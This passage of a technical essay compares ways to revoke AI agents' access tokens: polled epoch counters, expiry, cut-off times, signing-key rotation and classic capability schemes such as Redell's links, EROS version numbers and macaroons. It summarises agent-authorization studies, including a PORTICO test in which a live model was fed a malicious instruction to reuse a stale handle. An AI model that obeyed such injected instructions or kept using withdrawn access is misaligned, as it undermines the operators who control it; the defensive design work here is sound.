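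If the company's gateway polls every five seconds and the delay is at most one second, old grants work for at most six seconds. The 200 agents can make up to 2,400 calls in that time. The average is about 1,400, because the next poll is on average two and a half seconds away. If the gateway fails open and the agents hold fresh 15-minute tokens, they could make 360,000 calls before the tokens expire.

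Expiry alone could also achieve a six-second limit, but the issuer would have to handle about 33 renewals a second. With 15-minute tokens and a polled counter, the issuer handles one renewal every four or five seconds and one poll every five seconds. The number of polls depends on the number of gateways, not the number of agents.

With a `max_age` of six seconds, however, one failed poll makes the gateway refuse everyone until the next poll succeeds. Allowing for one failure raises `max_age` to $2p + d$, or 11 seconds, and the worst case to 4,400 calls. The normal case is still six seconds.

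The issuer can also push the new value to the gateways as soon as it changes. *revocation is in* (Burke, 2014) described a design for Keycloak, an open-source login server, in which an administrator sets a "Not Before" time and applications must reject tokens issued earlier. Keycloak can push this time to applications that have registered an address for it, and it also includes the time in its replies when it issues access tokens. The Keycloak software in each application checks the time before each request. *Clarification for using Revocation Policies and Push Revocation* (Thorgersen, 2015) adds that each application should store the time it receives. An application that kept it only in memory would lose it when it restarted.

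With push, a gateway that receives no message can't distinguish between an unchanged value and a lost update. The issuer can solve this by sending a regular heartbeat, a short message that repeats the current value. If the heartbeats stop, the gateway fails closed. The table compares the options for one gateway, again with a delay of at most one second.

| Method | Messages | How long old grants can work |
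|---|---|---|
| Lookup at every call | 400 a second | Only calls that have already passed the check |
| Poll every 5 seconds | 0.2 a second | 6 seconds |
| Push with a heartbeat every 5 seconds | 0.2 a second, plus one per revocation | 1 second, or 6 if the message is lost |
| Push alone | One per revocation | 1 second, or until expiry if the message is lost |

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, measured a delay much shorter than one second. In their design, an agent can only propose changes to a company's servers. For each approved change, a control service issues a signed certificate marked with a "revocation epoch". A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate and carries out the change. If the epoch advances after a firewall change is approved but before it is carried out, the broker abandons the change. New epochs reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds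 in 95% of cases. But the whole system, including its three brokers, ran on one workstation with simulated cloud services, so the figure is weak evidence about delays in a network that spans several regions.

Large cloud services are much slower. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, checks the permissions behind temporary credentials every time someone uses them. Yet AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a change to those permissions may not take effect for a few minutes. Checking at every call can therefore still miss a recent change if the check reads an old copy of the rules. Microsoft also says there may be a delay of a few minutes when an administrator revokes a user's sign-in sessions.

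With a delivery delay of three minutes, the company's agents could make 74,000 calls after an increment instead of 2,400. Polling every second instead of every five seconds would prevent only 1,600 of those calls. An operator should therefore measure the delay before polling more often.

An operator can also choose to fail closed for only some actions. When a broker can't obtain fresh revocation data, He and Yu require it to refuse actions with serious consequences, such as opening a firewall or exporting logs. They don't require this for minor, reversible jobs such as restarting a simple service.

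### Lagging gateways, old backups and renewals

With several gateways, some receive a new counter value before others. Suppose the counter has just moved to 8, and an agent presents a token marked 8 to a gateway that still holds 7. If the gateway requires an exact match, it rejects this valid token until its next poll. If it rejects only lower numbers, it accepts the token, and it also continues to accept tokens marked 7. He and Yu give both rules. In their prose, the broker rejects certificates from older epochs, but their formula requires the two values to be equal.

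A better rule is for the gateway to raise its own value to 8 as soon as it receives a token marked 8, since only the issuer could have signed that token and the counter must therefore have reached 8. The gateway must check the signature first, or anyone could send a forged token marked 1,000,000 and cause the gateway to refuse every real one. The gateway also shouldn't count the token as a successful poll, since the issuer may have moved on to 9 after signing it.

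A counter can also go backwards if the issuer's database fails and an administrator restores an old backup. Suppose the counter had reached 42 and the backup contains 38. Gateways that still hold 42 will reject every new token, which stops work but gives nobody extra access. A gateway that restarts and loads 38 is more dangerous, because it accepts unexpired tokens marked 38 to 41 that the issuer had already cancelled. The next revocation will also partly fail, because it raises the counter only to 39, and tokens marked 39 to 42 from before the crash still pass.

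Gateways should therefore store the highest value they have seen and never accept a lower one from the issuer. After a restore, the issuer should set its counter well above any value it could have used, such as 1,000,000, before it signs anything. If the old maximum is uncertain, replacing the signing key also works.

It is easy to forget that the agent can renew its token. Suppose an operator raises the counter from 7 to 8 to stop an agent, and the agent's next call fails. The agent then presents its refresh token, as it would after any expiry, and the issuer gives it a token marked 8. The increment has delayed the agent by only about a second.

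The operator should block the agent's renewals first and then advance the counter. If the operator instead advances the counter at noon and blocks renewals five seconds later, an agent that renews three seconds after noon gets a token that is valid for 15 minutes. Even in the right order, a renewal that passed the issuer's check just before the block may finish just after the counter advances. The issuer can prevent this by making both changes in a single database transaction that no renewal can overlap, or by letting renewals in progress finish before it advances the counter.

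Microsoft instructs administrators to disable a user's account before revoking its refresh tokens. This prevents new tokens, but applications that rely on access tokens continue to admit the user until those tokens expire. An epoch counter would let applications reject them sooner.

AWS's *Revoke user access* starts with a rule that denies everything to the user's ID. This rule can come first because, unlike an increment, it also covers sessions that the user starts later. The administrator then removes the user's assignments, so the user can't take on more roles, and deletes the active login session. The rule has to stay in place for at least 12 hours, because without it any session that hasn't expired would start working again. An epoch counter needs no waiting period because it never returns to an old value.

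Sometimes an operator wants to increment the epoch counter without blocking renewal. If a thief has copied access tokens but no refresh tokens, this shuts out the thief while letting the real agents renew and continue working.

### How much one increment should cancel

With one counter for the whole company, stopping one customer's four agents also interrupts the other 196. If the company keeps a counter for each of its 50 customers, an increment affects only four agents. If it keeps a counter for each of the 200 agents, it can stop a single agent.

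Even that may be too broad. One of the billing agents might be moving code to the new library and also installing security updates. When the migration ends, a counter for that task can cancel the agent's migration tokens without affecting its update tokens. The agent then needs a separate token for each task, and the issuer must create a counter whenever a task begins. The gateway can delete a task's counter once the last token for it has expired, as long as it refuses tokens for tasks it doesn't recognise.

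Adding counters need not add many messages. At each poll, the gateway can request only the values that have changed since the last poll, and the response will usually be empty.

A company will probably want several scopes at once, so that it can stop one task on an ordinary day and the entire fleet in an emergency. Each token then records a value for every scope that applies to it, for example 7 for the company, 3 for the customer and 12 for the task. If $e_s$ is the value in the token for scope $s$ and $E_s$ the current value, the gateway accepts the token only if

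$$e_s \ge E_s \quad \text{for every scope } s.$$

Keycloak got its equivalent of this condition wrong in two ways. An administrator can set a "Not Before" time for a realm, which is a group of users and applications managed together, or for one client application. Keycloak should reject a token issued before either time. According to Red Hat's *Client not-before revocation ignored when realm not-before is older but nonzero* (2026), it ignored a client's time if the realm had an older one. If the realm's time was Monday at nine and the client's was Tuesday at noon, a token issued on Tuesday at eleven still worked. Its holder could read user data and refresh the token, so access could continue after the token expired.

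Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8922* describes the reverse fault. If an administrator had set both times, Keycloak didn't properly apply the realm's time when an application checked whether a token was still active. In both cases, tokens could remain usable after an administrator had revoked them and seen the correct setting on the screen. A test with only one scope wouldn't have found either fault, so systems with several scopes need tests that combine them, with each scope's time in turn as the most recent.

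### Cut-off times and signing keys

Keycloak's "Not Before" is similar to an epoch counter but uses a cut-off time. The verifier refuses every token issued before that time. Many tokens already contain their time of issue, so the issuer doesn't need to add a field.

AWS uses a cut-off time to revoke sessions for roles, which are sets of permissions that people and programs take on temporarily. A session can last 12 hours, so waiting for it to expire may take a long time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, when an administrator revokes a role's active sessions, AWS attaches a rule to the role that denies every action to credentials issued before the cut-off. It sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future because someone might renew a session while the rule is still spreading through AWS's systems. Sessions that begin after the cut-off work normally, so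 a holder who can still take on the role can start a new session and regain access. AWS therefore tells administrators to change the permissions as well if someone has compromised the credentials.

A small drawback of the 30-second margin is that if an agent loses its session and immediately gets another, AWS refuses that one too. The agent has to request a new session after the cut-off.

The rule affects everyone who uses the role. An administrator can instead deny access to only one user, one session or one "source identity", a label that the issuer attaches to a session. The label stays the same if the holder uses one role to take on another, but the session's name may change.

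Cut-off times, unlike counters, depend on accurate clocks. If the clock on one of the issuer's servers is 40 seconds fast, a token issued 20 seconds before the cut-off is stamped 20 seconds after it and stays valid. The administrator therefore has to move the cut-off later by at least the largest clock error. But cut-off times work better than counters after a system is restored from an old backup. The restored system may have lost earlier cut-offs, but the next one cancels every token issued before it. A restored counter may still be lower than the numbers on old tokens, even after its next increase.

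Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, offers a version that also handles renewals. Firebase's *Manage User Sessions* describes a check that compares a stored revocation time with the time the user logged in, rather than the time the token was issued. Renewing a token doesn't change the login time, so the user has to log in again after a revocation. However, Firebase's server software checks for revocation only if the developer turns on the `checkRevoked` setting. Without it, the verifier relies on expiry alone, even though revocation appears to work everywhere else.

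Replacing the signing key is the least selective of these methods. In a routine replacement, the issuer signs new tokens with a new key, and gateways keep the old public key until the last old token has expired. In an emergency, gateways delete the old public key immediately, which invalidates every token signed with the matching secret key. Deleting the key has the same effect as incrementing the counter, and the same time limit applies, with $p$ as the interval at which gateways fetch the list of valid keys. He and Yu include a version of this among their ways of withdrawing authority, in which certificates tied to the broker's old keys stop working when it gets new ones.

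Replacing the signing key is slow and disruptive, but it is the only one of the three methods that helps if the key is stolen. Advancing the counter is useless then, because the thief can write any epoch or time of issue into a forged token. If gateways raise their own epoch whenever a signed token carries a higher one, the thief can also shut out every legitimate agent with a single forged token. Using a separate key for each customer would limit the damage to four agents, but the issuer would have to manage 50 keys.

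### Ending access when a task closes

All these methods require someone to decide that a grant should end. The counter doesn't advance by itself when the billing agents finish the migration on Wednesday. Two designs from 2026 connect the counter to events that a computer can detect.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent's language model and its tools. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting in one file and pass it on to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO compares the request with a written contract for the task and issues handles, which are references that each allow one kind of operation on one file. The handles belong to an epoch that covers only this episode of the work. Once the tests pass, PORTICO closes the episode, removes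 the handles from the options it presents to the model, and refuses any later attempt to use them.

Only certain events can close an episode, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started, a signal from the workflow software or a decision by an authorised person. The model can't keep its access by claiming that it hasn't finished. Once the episode is closed, the model can't renew its access or get it back by asking again, because PORTICO issues new handles only after another event of this kind.

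Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of closing episodes by comparing PORTICO with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read a file again after the episode had closed, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. In a separate check, six fixed scripts tried to write to a file with an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version blocked none.

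These results show that the mechanism works, but they follow almost directly from the design, since the two versions differed only in the withdrawal being tested. The runs used small, purpose-built code repositories, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples. A further test used a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, in six cases where it used a handle legitimately and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. PORTICO blocked all six attempts to change files, alter version-control data or contact outside servers, while the version without withdrawal allowed all six.

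None of this measures how often an agent would misuse leftover access on its own. In one run of 14 tasks on real Python projects, the agent caused no forbidden effects under any of the six setups, including one with full access throughout. Fourteen tasks are too few to detect a rare problem, but they suggest leftover access does no harm on most ordinary jobs.

Withdrawing access also lowered the completion rate. In additional tests on real projects, PORTICO completed the work in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version that never withdrew access completed it in all 42. Some contracts closed an episode too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request access again.

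It is less clear whether removing old handles from the model's options helps more than refusing them alone. In 20 runs, agents made 67 forbidden attempts with PORTICO and 84 with a version that displayed more options but enforced the same rules. In another eight episodes, they made 48 with PORTICO and 39 with the other version. Both versions blocked all of these attempts, so the evidence is stronger for the check than for the shorter list of options.

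### Ending access when its justification changes

The reason for trusting an agent with a task may disappear before the task is finished. The billing agents had permission to deploy without human review because their code handled invented data, but then it began to receive real invoices. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) presents ACCA, a system designed for such changes.

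ACCA records the evidence behind each agent's authority and the conditions under which that evidence applies. For example, tests in a calm market may justify letting a trading agent place large orders. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. ACCA then works out which claims about the agent have lost their support, and a policy translates the remaining claims into new permissions and limits, which can never exceed a maximum that the agent's owner has set.

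The epoch advances only if this calculation changes the agent's authority, so a market shift that leaves the agent's limits unchanged doesn't cancel anything. This avoids many needless interruptions, but not all of them. Under Shajari's rule, any change in authority advances the epoch, including an increase, so an order that is acceptable both before and after the change still needs a new authorisation.

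Shajari illustrates the rule with an order that the system authorises under epoch 41 and queues. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch moves to 42. A program checks the order at the end of the queue and rejects it, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. Nobody has edited a policy or withdrawn a permission, so a system that responded only to those events would have let the order through.

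Some changes, such as withdrawing one approval, affect a single action and not the agent's general authority. ACCA can give these changes a separate version number, so the system can reject that action without cancelling everything else the agent has in progress.

The order in the queue is an illustration, not a measurement. Shajari did test the rejection of outdated actions, but only in prepared trading scenarios, with the checks made at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. The tests show that the program can follow the rule in those scenarios, but not how it would perform with a real exchange or with evidence less tidy than a market indicator.

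ACCA also has to detect the change. A market feed reports volatility continuously, but the customer with the real invoices may not report them to anyone, in which case the epoch does not advance.

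## How do expiry and epochs compare with classic capability revocation?

Operating-system designers faced this problem half a century before companies ran AI agents. In their systems, a program held a capability for each file or device it could use, and it could pass a copy to another program without asking anyone. This made sharing easy, but whoever had granted the access didn't know where the copies were and so couldn't revoke them. Several of the designers' solutions resemble the epoch counter, and some of the solutions can withdraw a power more precisely than an expiry time can.

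### Can anyone revoke a capability?

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, illustrated the difficulty of revoking a capability using two programs, A and B, and an object X. A gives B a copy of its capability for X. Later A trusts B less and sends a weaker capability to replace it. But B can keep the old one and may already have passed copies to other programs, so A has to assume that B still has every right it ever received.

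Several later papers treated this as a basic defect of capability systems. Miller, Yee and Shapiro called that view the "Irrevocability Myth" in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They quoted a 2001 paper in which Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that revocation is "infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references.

They reply with a small construction. Suppose a program, Alice, wants to give another program, Bob, access to a third, Carol, and to be able to end that access later. Alice creates two connected objects, F and R. Any message sent to F passes through R to Carol. Alice gives Bob a capability for F and keeps R, and Bob uses F as if it were Carol. To end the access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol. If Bob has given Ted a copy of F, Ted loses access at the same moment, even if Alice doesn't know he exists, because F was all Bob had to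 give him.

Miller and colleagues concede that Alice hasn't revoked the capability itself. Bob still holds the forwarder F, but it no longer forwards his messages. This distinction would hardly matter to a customer who wants agents to stop deploying code.

Miller and colleagues' other concession, which matters more here, is that the claim is true of capabilities that work like copyable keys, where each key opens its lock directly with no object in between. Their example is SPKI, a scheme of signed certificates that a holder can copy to anyone. Somebody could build a forwarder for such certificates, but Miller and colleagues hadn't heard of anyone doing so. They still call the claim false without qualification, because all the major capability systems they knew used references to objects, not keys.

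The maintenance company's self-contained tokens are much closer to SPKI certificates than to those references, and the "myth" is true of them if the gateway checks only the signature.

*Capability Myths Demolished* also drew objections in a cryptography mailing list thread of the same name. Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015), complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each criticism with an extension of the capability model. Gutmann (2015) compared the paper's approach to defending monorails or communism with well-chosen examples and solutions that needn't work in practice.

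Leichter is partly right about revocation, because Redell had to change his example system before his scheme would work on it. Gutmann's objection is weaker. Miller and colleagues name one system that implemented Redell's method, CAP-III, and two that made it faster by caching the result, KeyKOS and EROS. KeyKOS had run production applications since 1983, according to Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*.

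Much of the disagreement comes from what the two sides count as part of the system. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro point out that earlier analyses looked only at the arrangement of access rights. Bob can reach F both before and after the revocation, so his own rights look the same. The revocation changes what R does with his messages. Anyone who ignores the behaviour of the programs in between will therefore conclude that Bob can keep whatever he once had.

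### Redell's links

Redell developed his version of the forwarder from a simpler idea, the caretaker, which is a program placed between B and the object X that passes on B's requests for as long as A allows it. Redell saw two drawbacks. Calling a program at every access is slow, especially if the access is only a read from memory. B also has to be changed to call a program where it used to read a file.

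He therefore replaced the program with a link, a tiny piece of memory that holds one capability. To give B revocable access to X, A goes through five steps:

1. A creates an empty link.
2. A makes an "indirect" capability that points to the link.
3. A copies its own capability for X into the link.
4. A reduces the rights of that copy to what B should have.
5. A gives B the indirect capability.

When B uses the indirect capability, the operating system follows it to the link, finds the capability for X and carries out the operation. A can take away B's right to write by repeating step 4 with fewer rights, or take away all of B's rights to X by destroying the link.

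Redell added the indirect type to the operating system. Without it, B would have to know how many links lay between itself and X. Worse, B could stop one link early, copy the real capability out of the link and keep it after the revocation. With the indirect type, the operating system follows the links itself and never shows B what they contain.

Anyone who receives an indirect capability can add another link before passing it on. If the rights stored along such a chain are $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, the program at the end has only those that appear in every one:

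$$r = r_1 \cap r_2 \cap \dots \cap r_n.$$

If B passes its access to D through a new link, B can later cut off D without affecting anyone else, and A can cut off both. B needs no special authority over X to do this. Redell thought it important for every distributor to have this power, not only the object's owner.

Each revocable grant needs its own link, which takes up memory. The system also has to follow the whole chain of links at every access, which Redell feared could be too slow for reads from memory. A program could also store an indirect capability in the link it points to, and the system would then follow that link forever.

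Most of these drawbacks are small for an agent, whose calls already travel over a network. In *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), a discussion of access tokens among capability researchers, Alan Karp remarked that any capability system can use caretakers. The maintenance company's gateway can be one. It would hold the real credentials for the repositories, and each agent's token would name only a record at the gateway. Deleting the record would end access for everyone using that token, including a thief with a copy. This works only if the agents have no other way into the repositories, such as a repository password they were given earlier.

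### Version numbers and secret numbers

Redell also mentioned a method with much less overhead. Every capability contains its object's identifier, so the owner can have the system give the object a new identifier. All outstanding capabilities then stop working because they contain the old identifier, and the owner receives a capability with the new one.

KeyKOS and its successor EROS used a number for this purpose. As Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, explains for EROS, each object has an "allocation count", and most capabilities carry a copy of its value. When the system rescinds an object, it adds one to the object's count. At each use it compares the two numbers. If $v$ is the count in the capability and $V$ the count on the object, it treats the capability as void unless

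$$v = V.$$

This is an epoch counter for a single object. It makes the same comparison as the company's gateway, and incrementing it cancels any number of capabilities without having to search for them.

Shapiro, Smith and Farber note that a version number also makes it simple to reallocate an object. If a program deletes a page of storage and the system assigns it to somebody else, old capabilities for the page must not open the new owner's data. Agent systems have the same problem with names. If a customer deletes a repository called "billing" and later creates another with that name, a token that contains only the name may work for both. Adding a version number to the name would prevent that.

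EROS has a second counter, the "call count", which works at the smaller scale of a single call. When one program calls another, the caller waits and the system gives the called program a capability for replying. Every call raises the count, and the reply capability contains the count for its own call, so a program that keeps an old reply capability can't use it to answer a later call. An agent system could treat human approval the same way, so that approval for one deployment wouldn't work for the next.

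Redell considered a similar comparison. In an early version of his scheme, the indirect capability pointed to a slot in A's memory. A could never reuse that slot, because B's old capability would then give B access to the new contents. To make slots reusable, he wrote, the system would have to store a slot identifier in both the capability and the slot and compare the two at every access. He judged this too cumbersome and gave each link its own piece of memory.

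Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, replaced the counter with a secret. Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse described the scheme in 1986. The server that manages an object chooses a random 48-bit number $C$ and keeps it in a table. A capability contains the server's address, the object's number, a list of rights and a check value. The owner's check value is $C$ itself. For a capability with fewer rights, the server computes

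$$\text{check} = f(C \oplus \text{rights}),$$

where $\oplus$ combines the two numbers bit by bit and $f$ is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can work back from the result to the input. When a program presents a capability, the server looks up $C$, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A holder who adds a right to the list can't produce the matching check value. To revoke, the owner asks the server to replace $C$ with a new random number. Every old capability for the object then fails, and the owner receives a new one.

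Amoeba's number serves as both an epoch and a signature. An ordinary epoch is easy to guess, so it relies on the token's signature for protection. $C$ has about 280 trillion possible values, so at the company's 400 calls a second, an attacker would need 11,000 years on average to find the right one. Modern systems use longer numbers because attackers can guess much faster.

Keeping $C$ secret is harder when there are several verifiers. Each must know $C$ to check a capability in Amoeba's way, and anyone who knows $C$ can make capabilities with full rights. Amoeba avoided this danger by leaving the check to the one server that managed the object. The company, by contrast, can give its current epoch, 8, to every gateway, because the number is useless to a thief who breaks into one.

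Unlike random numbers, epochs also increase over time, so a gateway that receives a signed token with a higher epoch than its own can update to that epoch. With two random numbers, it couldn't determine which was newer.

### Trees of derived capabilities

A version number cancels every capability for an object, while a link cancels only those that A handed out through it. Redell wanted the precision of links without building them by hand, so he proposed that the operating system record capabilities in a family tree. The first capability for an object is the root. A program can make an ordinary copy, which has the same position in the tree and the same rights, or a "son", which sits one level below. Removing a right from a capability also removes that right from all its descendants.

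A program must therefore decide beforehand which copies it might want to revoke. Redell advised handing out a son whenever there was any doubt about the recipient. He argued that the doubts that lead someone to restrict a capability are also a reason to make it revocable.

seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose correctness researchers have proved mathematically, has a related scheme. The seL4 manual describes how a program can "mint" a new capability from one it holds, with the same rights or fewer but never more. The kernel records what came from what. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel goes through everything derived from it and removes each one from its holder. Bob isn't left with a useless F, since his capability has gone.

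Classic revocation deletes the derived capabilities, so later uses need no revocation check. The work happens at revocation and grows with the number of derived capabilities. By contrast, raising a version number takes the same amount of work however many capabilities it revokes.

seL4's tree was also less deep than its description suggests. *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, a question on the project's mailing list, quoted the manual for an earlier version, 1.3, under which ordinary original capabilities could have only one level of derived ones. If A gave a capability to B and B gave one to C, both were children of A's. A could revoke them, but B couldn't take back what it had given to C. A company that wants a supervising agent to be able to dismiss its own helpers needs a deeper tree than that.

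### Searching memory

CHERI processors make it practical to look for every copy of a capability. On these processors, a pointer (a program's reference to a place in memory) is itself a capability, with fixed limits and a hidden tag that shows it is genuine. Software can't forge the tag, so the operating system can tell a real capability from a number that resembles one.

*Capability Revocation*, a wiki page of the CheriBSD operating system, describes a sweep that stops a program from using memory after freeing it. When a program frees a block, the memory allocator quarantines the block instead of reusing it immediately, and marks it in a separate map. The system then checks everywhere the program could be keeping a capability: its memory, the processor's registers, and certain requests that the kernel has stored for it. If a capability starts inside a marked block, the system removes its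 tag and permissions. The allocator can safely reuse the block only after the sweep.

The map has to cover the whole block, not just its first address, because the program may have made a capability for a smaller piece in the middle. The system checks where a capability starts rather than the address it currently points to, which can lie outside the block.

Nobody can sweep the internet for copies of a bearer token, which may be in a log file, a helper agent's notes or a thief's laptop. But the quarantine would also work for agents. An old capability still opens a quarantined block until the sweep ends, but the block contains nothing new. In the billing example, the customer could hold back the real invoices until every token issued for the test data had expired. The old tokens would keep working for up to 15 minutes but would give access only to invented invoices.

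### Expiry conditions in macaroons

The schemes so far need a record that someone can change after handing out the capability. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that can contain all their own limits. Any holder can add conditions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them.

The service creates one with a secret key $k$ and an identifier. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key:

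$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier}).$$

To add a condition $c_i$, a holder uses the previous code as the key for the next:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The holder then passes on the identifier, the conditions and the last code, but not the earlier codes. The service, which knows $k$, can repeat the calculation and check that every condition is true. To delete the last condition, a recipient would need the previous code, which they can't work out from the one they received.

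Suppose a billing agent holds a macaroon that expires at 12:11. At 11:58 it starts a helper to run the tests, and gives it a copy of the macaroon with two added restrictions, "only run tests" and "before 12:03". The agent doesn't have to contact the issuer, and the helper loses its access at 12:03 even if the agent has crashed. With an ordinary signed token, only the issuer can produce a copy with an earlier expiry time.

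However, adding a condition can't revoke a macaroon the helper already has, because the helper keeps the version without the condition. A macaroon can also require fresh confirmation from another service, which can revoke it early by refusing, but this brings back the need to contact that service. Deleting $k$ cancels every macaroon made from it, much as deleting a public key cancels signed tokens.

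### What a kernel has that a gateway lacks

The older schemes are fast largely because they run in one place. Bomberger and colleagues explain that in KeyKOS, only the kernel can read the contents of a capability, and programs can act on other objects only through the kernel. The kernel can check the single current version number each time a capability is used, whereas a gateway that polls relies on a copy that may be several seconds old.

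Even a kernel keeps some copies. To make memory access fast, EROS translates capabilities into page tables, which the processor reads without involving the kernel. Raising a version number would not affect a translation already in a page table, so EROS tracks which entries depend on which capabilities and can remove them. An issuer can keep a similar record of its gateways, but to change a value in a gateway it has to send a message, which may arrive late or not at all.

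Because EROS has only one current value, it can also require the two numbers to match exactly, but a gateway works better if it refuses only lower numbers.

*Delegation technologies* (Karp and Rice, 2026) discusses what to do when the person who would revoke a power may be out of contact. One suggestion is a dead man's switch, which ends the power when that person disappears. A lease or a short expiry window with renewal does this.

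Revocation through derivation trees can fail when programs work offline. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case where an operator revokes an agent's authority while one of its descendants is disconnected. The descendant's own descendant may later present a stored grant that still looks valid. They propose comparing every grant's full ancestry with the current list of revocations just before the action takes effect, which again requires an up-to-date record in one place.

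### What each scheme can express

An operator may care about more than speed. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues published a classification that separates revocations by propagation, dominance and resilience. Each dimension has two values, which gives eight kinds of revocation.

Propagation concerns whether revoking a holder's permission also revokes it for anyone the holder passed it to. If an engineer moves to another team, the colleagues she authorised should probably keep their access, but they should probably lose it if she has abused her position. Likewise, the helpers that an agent coordinates should probably keep their access if the operator is replacing the agent with a newer model, but should probably lose it if the operator has discovered that the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

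Links, derivation trees and object version numbers suit the attack, since they also remove the access that the agent passed on. They suit the replacement less well, because the operator has to give the helpers new access before cutting off the old. With expiry, the issuer can stop renewing the coordinator's token and keep renewing the helpers' tokens, provided each helper has its own. An epoch counter can either end the helpers' access or preserve it, because advancing the coordinator's counter ends the helpers' tokens only if they record that counter as well as their own.

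Dominance concerns a holder who has the same permission from more than one source. Redell gives the example of a program that received capabilities for X from both B and C. He thought revoking B's grant should leave C's intact, and links achieve this. Changing an object's version number cancels both grants, along with everyone else's capabilities for that object. With epochs, the result depends on the counter's scope. Advancing the counter for one task leaves the agent's other tokens working, even if they allow the same operations, while advancing a counter for the whole agent ends all its tokens, whoever approved them.

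Resilience concerns whether a revocation lasts. If an operator deletes a permission, somebody can grant it again immediately, but if the operator records a prohibition, it overrides later grants. AWS's rule that denies everything to a user's ID is a prohibition. Expiry and epochs only end existing grants, so an operator has to block renewals separately. *Revocation in the privilege calculus* applies the classification to certificates that grant authority, but leaves out resilience because that property does not apply to that framework.

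The table compares the schemes on more practical points. "Derived grants" are grants that a holder has passed on or made from its own. The last column applies when the issuer or owner can't reach the place where the check happens.

| Scheme | Speed | What one revocation ends | Derived grants | Cost per use | Stored state | If the network is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link or forwarder | Next use | Access through that link | End too | One step per link | One link per revocable grant | The link stays open |
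| Amoeba's secret number | Next use | All capabilities for the object | End too | One lookup and calculation | One number per object | Old capabilities still work |
| EROS version number | Next use | All capabilities for the object | End too | One comparison | One number per object and capability | Does not arise on one machine |
| seL4 derivation tree | When the kernel finishes removing them | One branch | End too | Nothing extra | Record of each derivation | Does not arise on one machine |
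| CHERI memory sweep | When the sweep finishes | All capabilities into a freed block | End too | Nothing extra | Map of quarantined memory | Does not arise on one machine |
| Expiry, including macaroons | End of the window | One grant and its copies | End if they expire no later | One look at the clock | None at the verifier | Grants still end on time, but nobody can renew |
| Polled epoch | Polling interval plus delay | All grants in the scope | End if they record the same counter | One comparison per scope | One number per scope | All grants stop if the gateway fails closed; old ones last until expiry if it fails open |

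Expiry is the only scheme in the table that ends a grant on time during a network failure without also stopping grants that nobody has revoked. It can do this because the token already contains the end time.

### Withdrawing one customer's power to deploy

Suppose the billing customer decides at noon that the four agents may keep changing code but may no longer deploy it. Each agent has started two helpers and given them both powers, so 12 programs can deploy. The helpers make their calls through the agent that started them, and the total stays at eight calls a second. One call in 100 is a deployment.

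With **indirection**, the gateway keeps two links for the customer, one to the repository and one to the deployment service. At noon the operator empties the deployment link. All 12 programs fail at their next attempt to deploy, but they can still write code as before. Deployments that have already passed the gateway continue. To let the operator stop a single agent and its helpers, the gateway would need a separate deployment link for each agent, or 200 for the whole company instead of 50.

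**A derivation tree** records which grant each of the others came from. The issuer holds the customer's original grant for deployment, the agents' four grants come from it, and the helpers' eight come from the agents'. If the gateway stores this tree, revoking everything below the original grant removes 12 entries, and revoking one agent's grant and everything below it removes three. A stolen copy of a token doesn't need its own entry, because it has the same identifier as the token it was copied from and stops working when that token is revoked. The right to write code must be in a separate tree, or revoking the agents' deployment grants would remove that right too.

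With expiry, the agents hold tokens that last 15 minutes, and the issuer withdraws the right to deploy by leaving it out when it renews each token. In the worst case, all the tokens are new when the right is withdrawn at noon, and the agents can make 7,200 more calls, about 72 of them deployments. If the renewals fall at random times, the average is half that. The agents can keep writing without interruption. A helper's token must expire no later than that of the agent that started it, or the helper could deploy for longer than the agent.

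With epochs, the company gives each customer a deployment counter, separate from the one for writing. The operator stops the issuer from granting this customer's agents the right to deploy, then raises the deployment counter from 3 to 4. If the gateway polls every five seconds with a delay of at most one second, the agents can make up to 48 more calls. On average, fewer than one of those calls will be a deployment.

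A token may contain both the right to write and the right to deploy. If the deployment counter has changed since the token was issued, a gateway that compares every counter at every call would refuse writes too. The gateway should therefore compare the deployment counter only when the agent tries to deploy. Redell's goals for a capability system likewise included the ability to revoke each right independently.

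Now suppose the connection between the issuer and the gateway fails just before noon. The operator can't empty the link or change the tree at the gateway, so both keep allowing deployments until the connection returns. The tokens expire by 12:15, but nobody can renew them, so the agents then can't write code either. A gateway that polls for epochs and fails closed stops the deployments within six seconds. If it fails closed for every operation, it also stops the other 49 customers' work. If it fails closed only for deployments, all 200 agents can still write code until their tokens expire.

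With a single gateway and a working connection, emptying the link is the fastest and most precise of the four. Gateways in several regions would each need a copy of the link, and the operator would have to change every copy. Links would then have the same delivery problem as epochs, and the gateways would have many more records to keep up to date.

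## What happens to powers an agent has passed to other agents?

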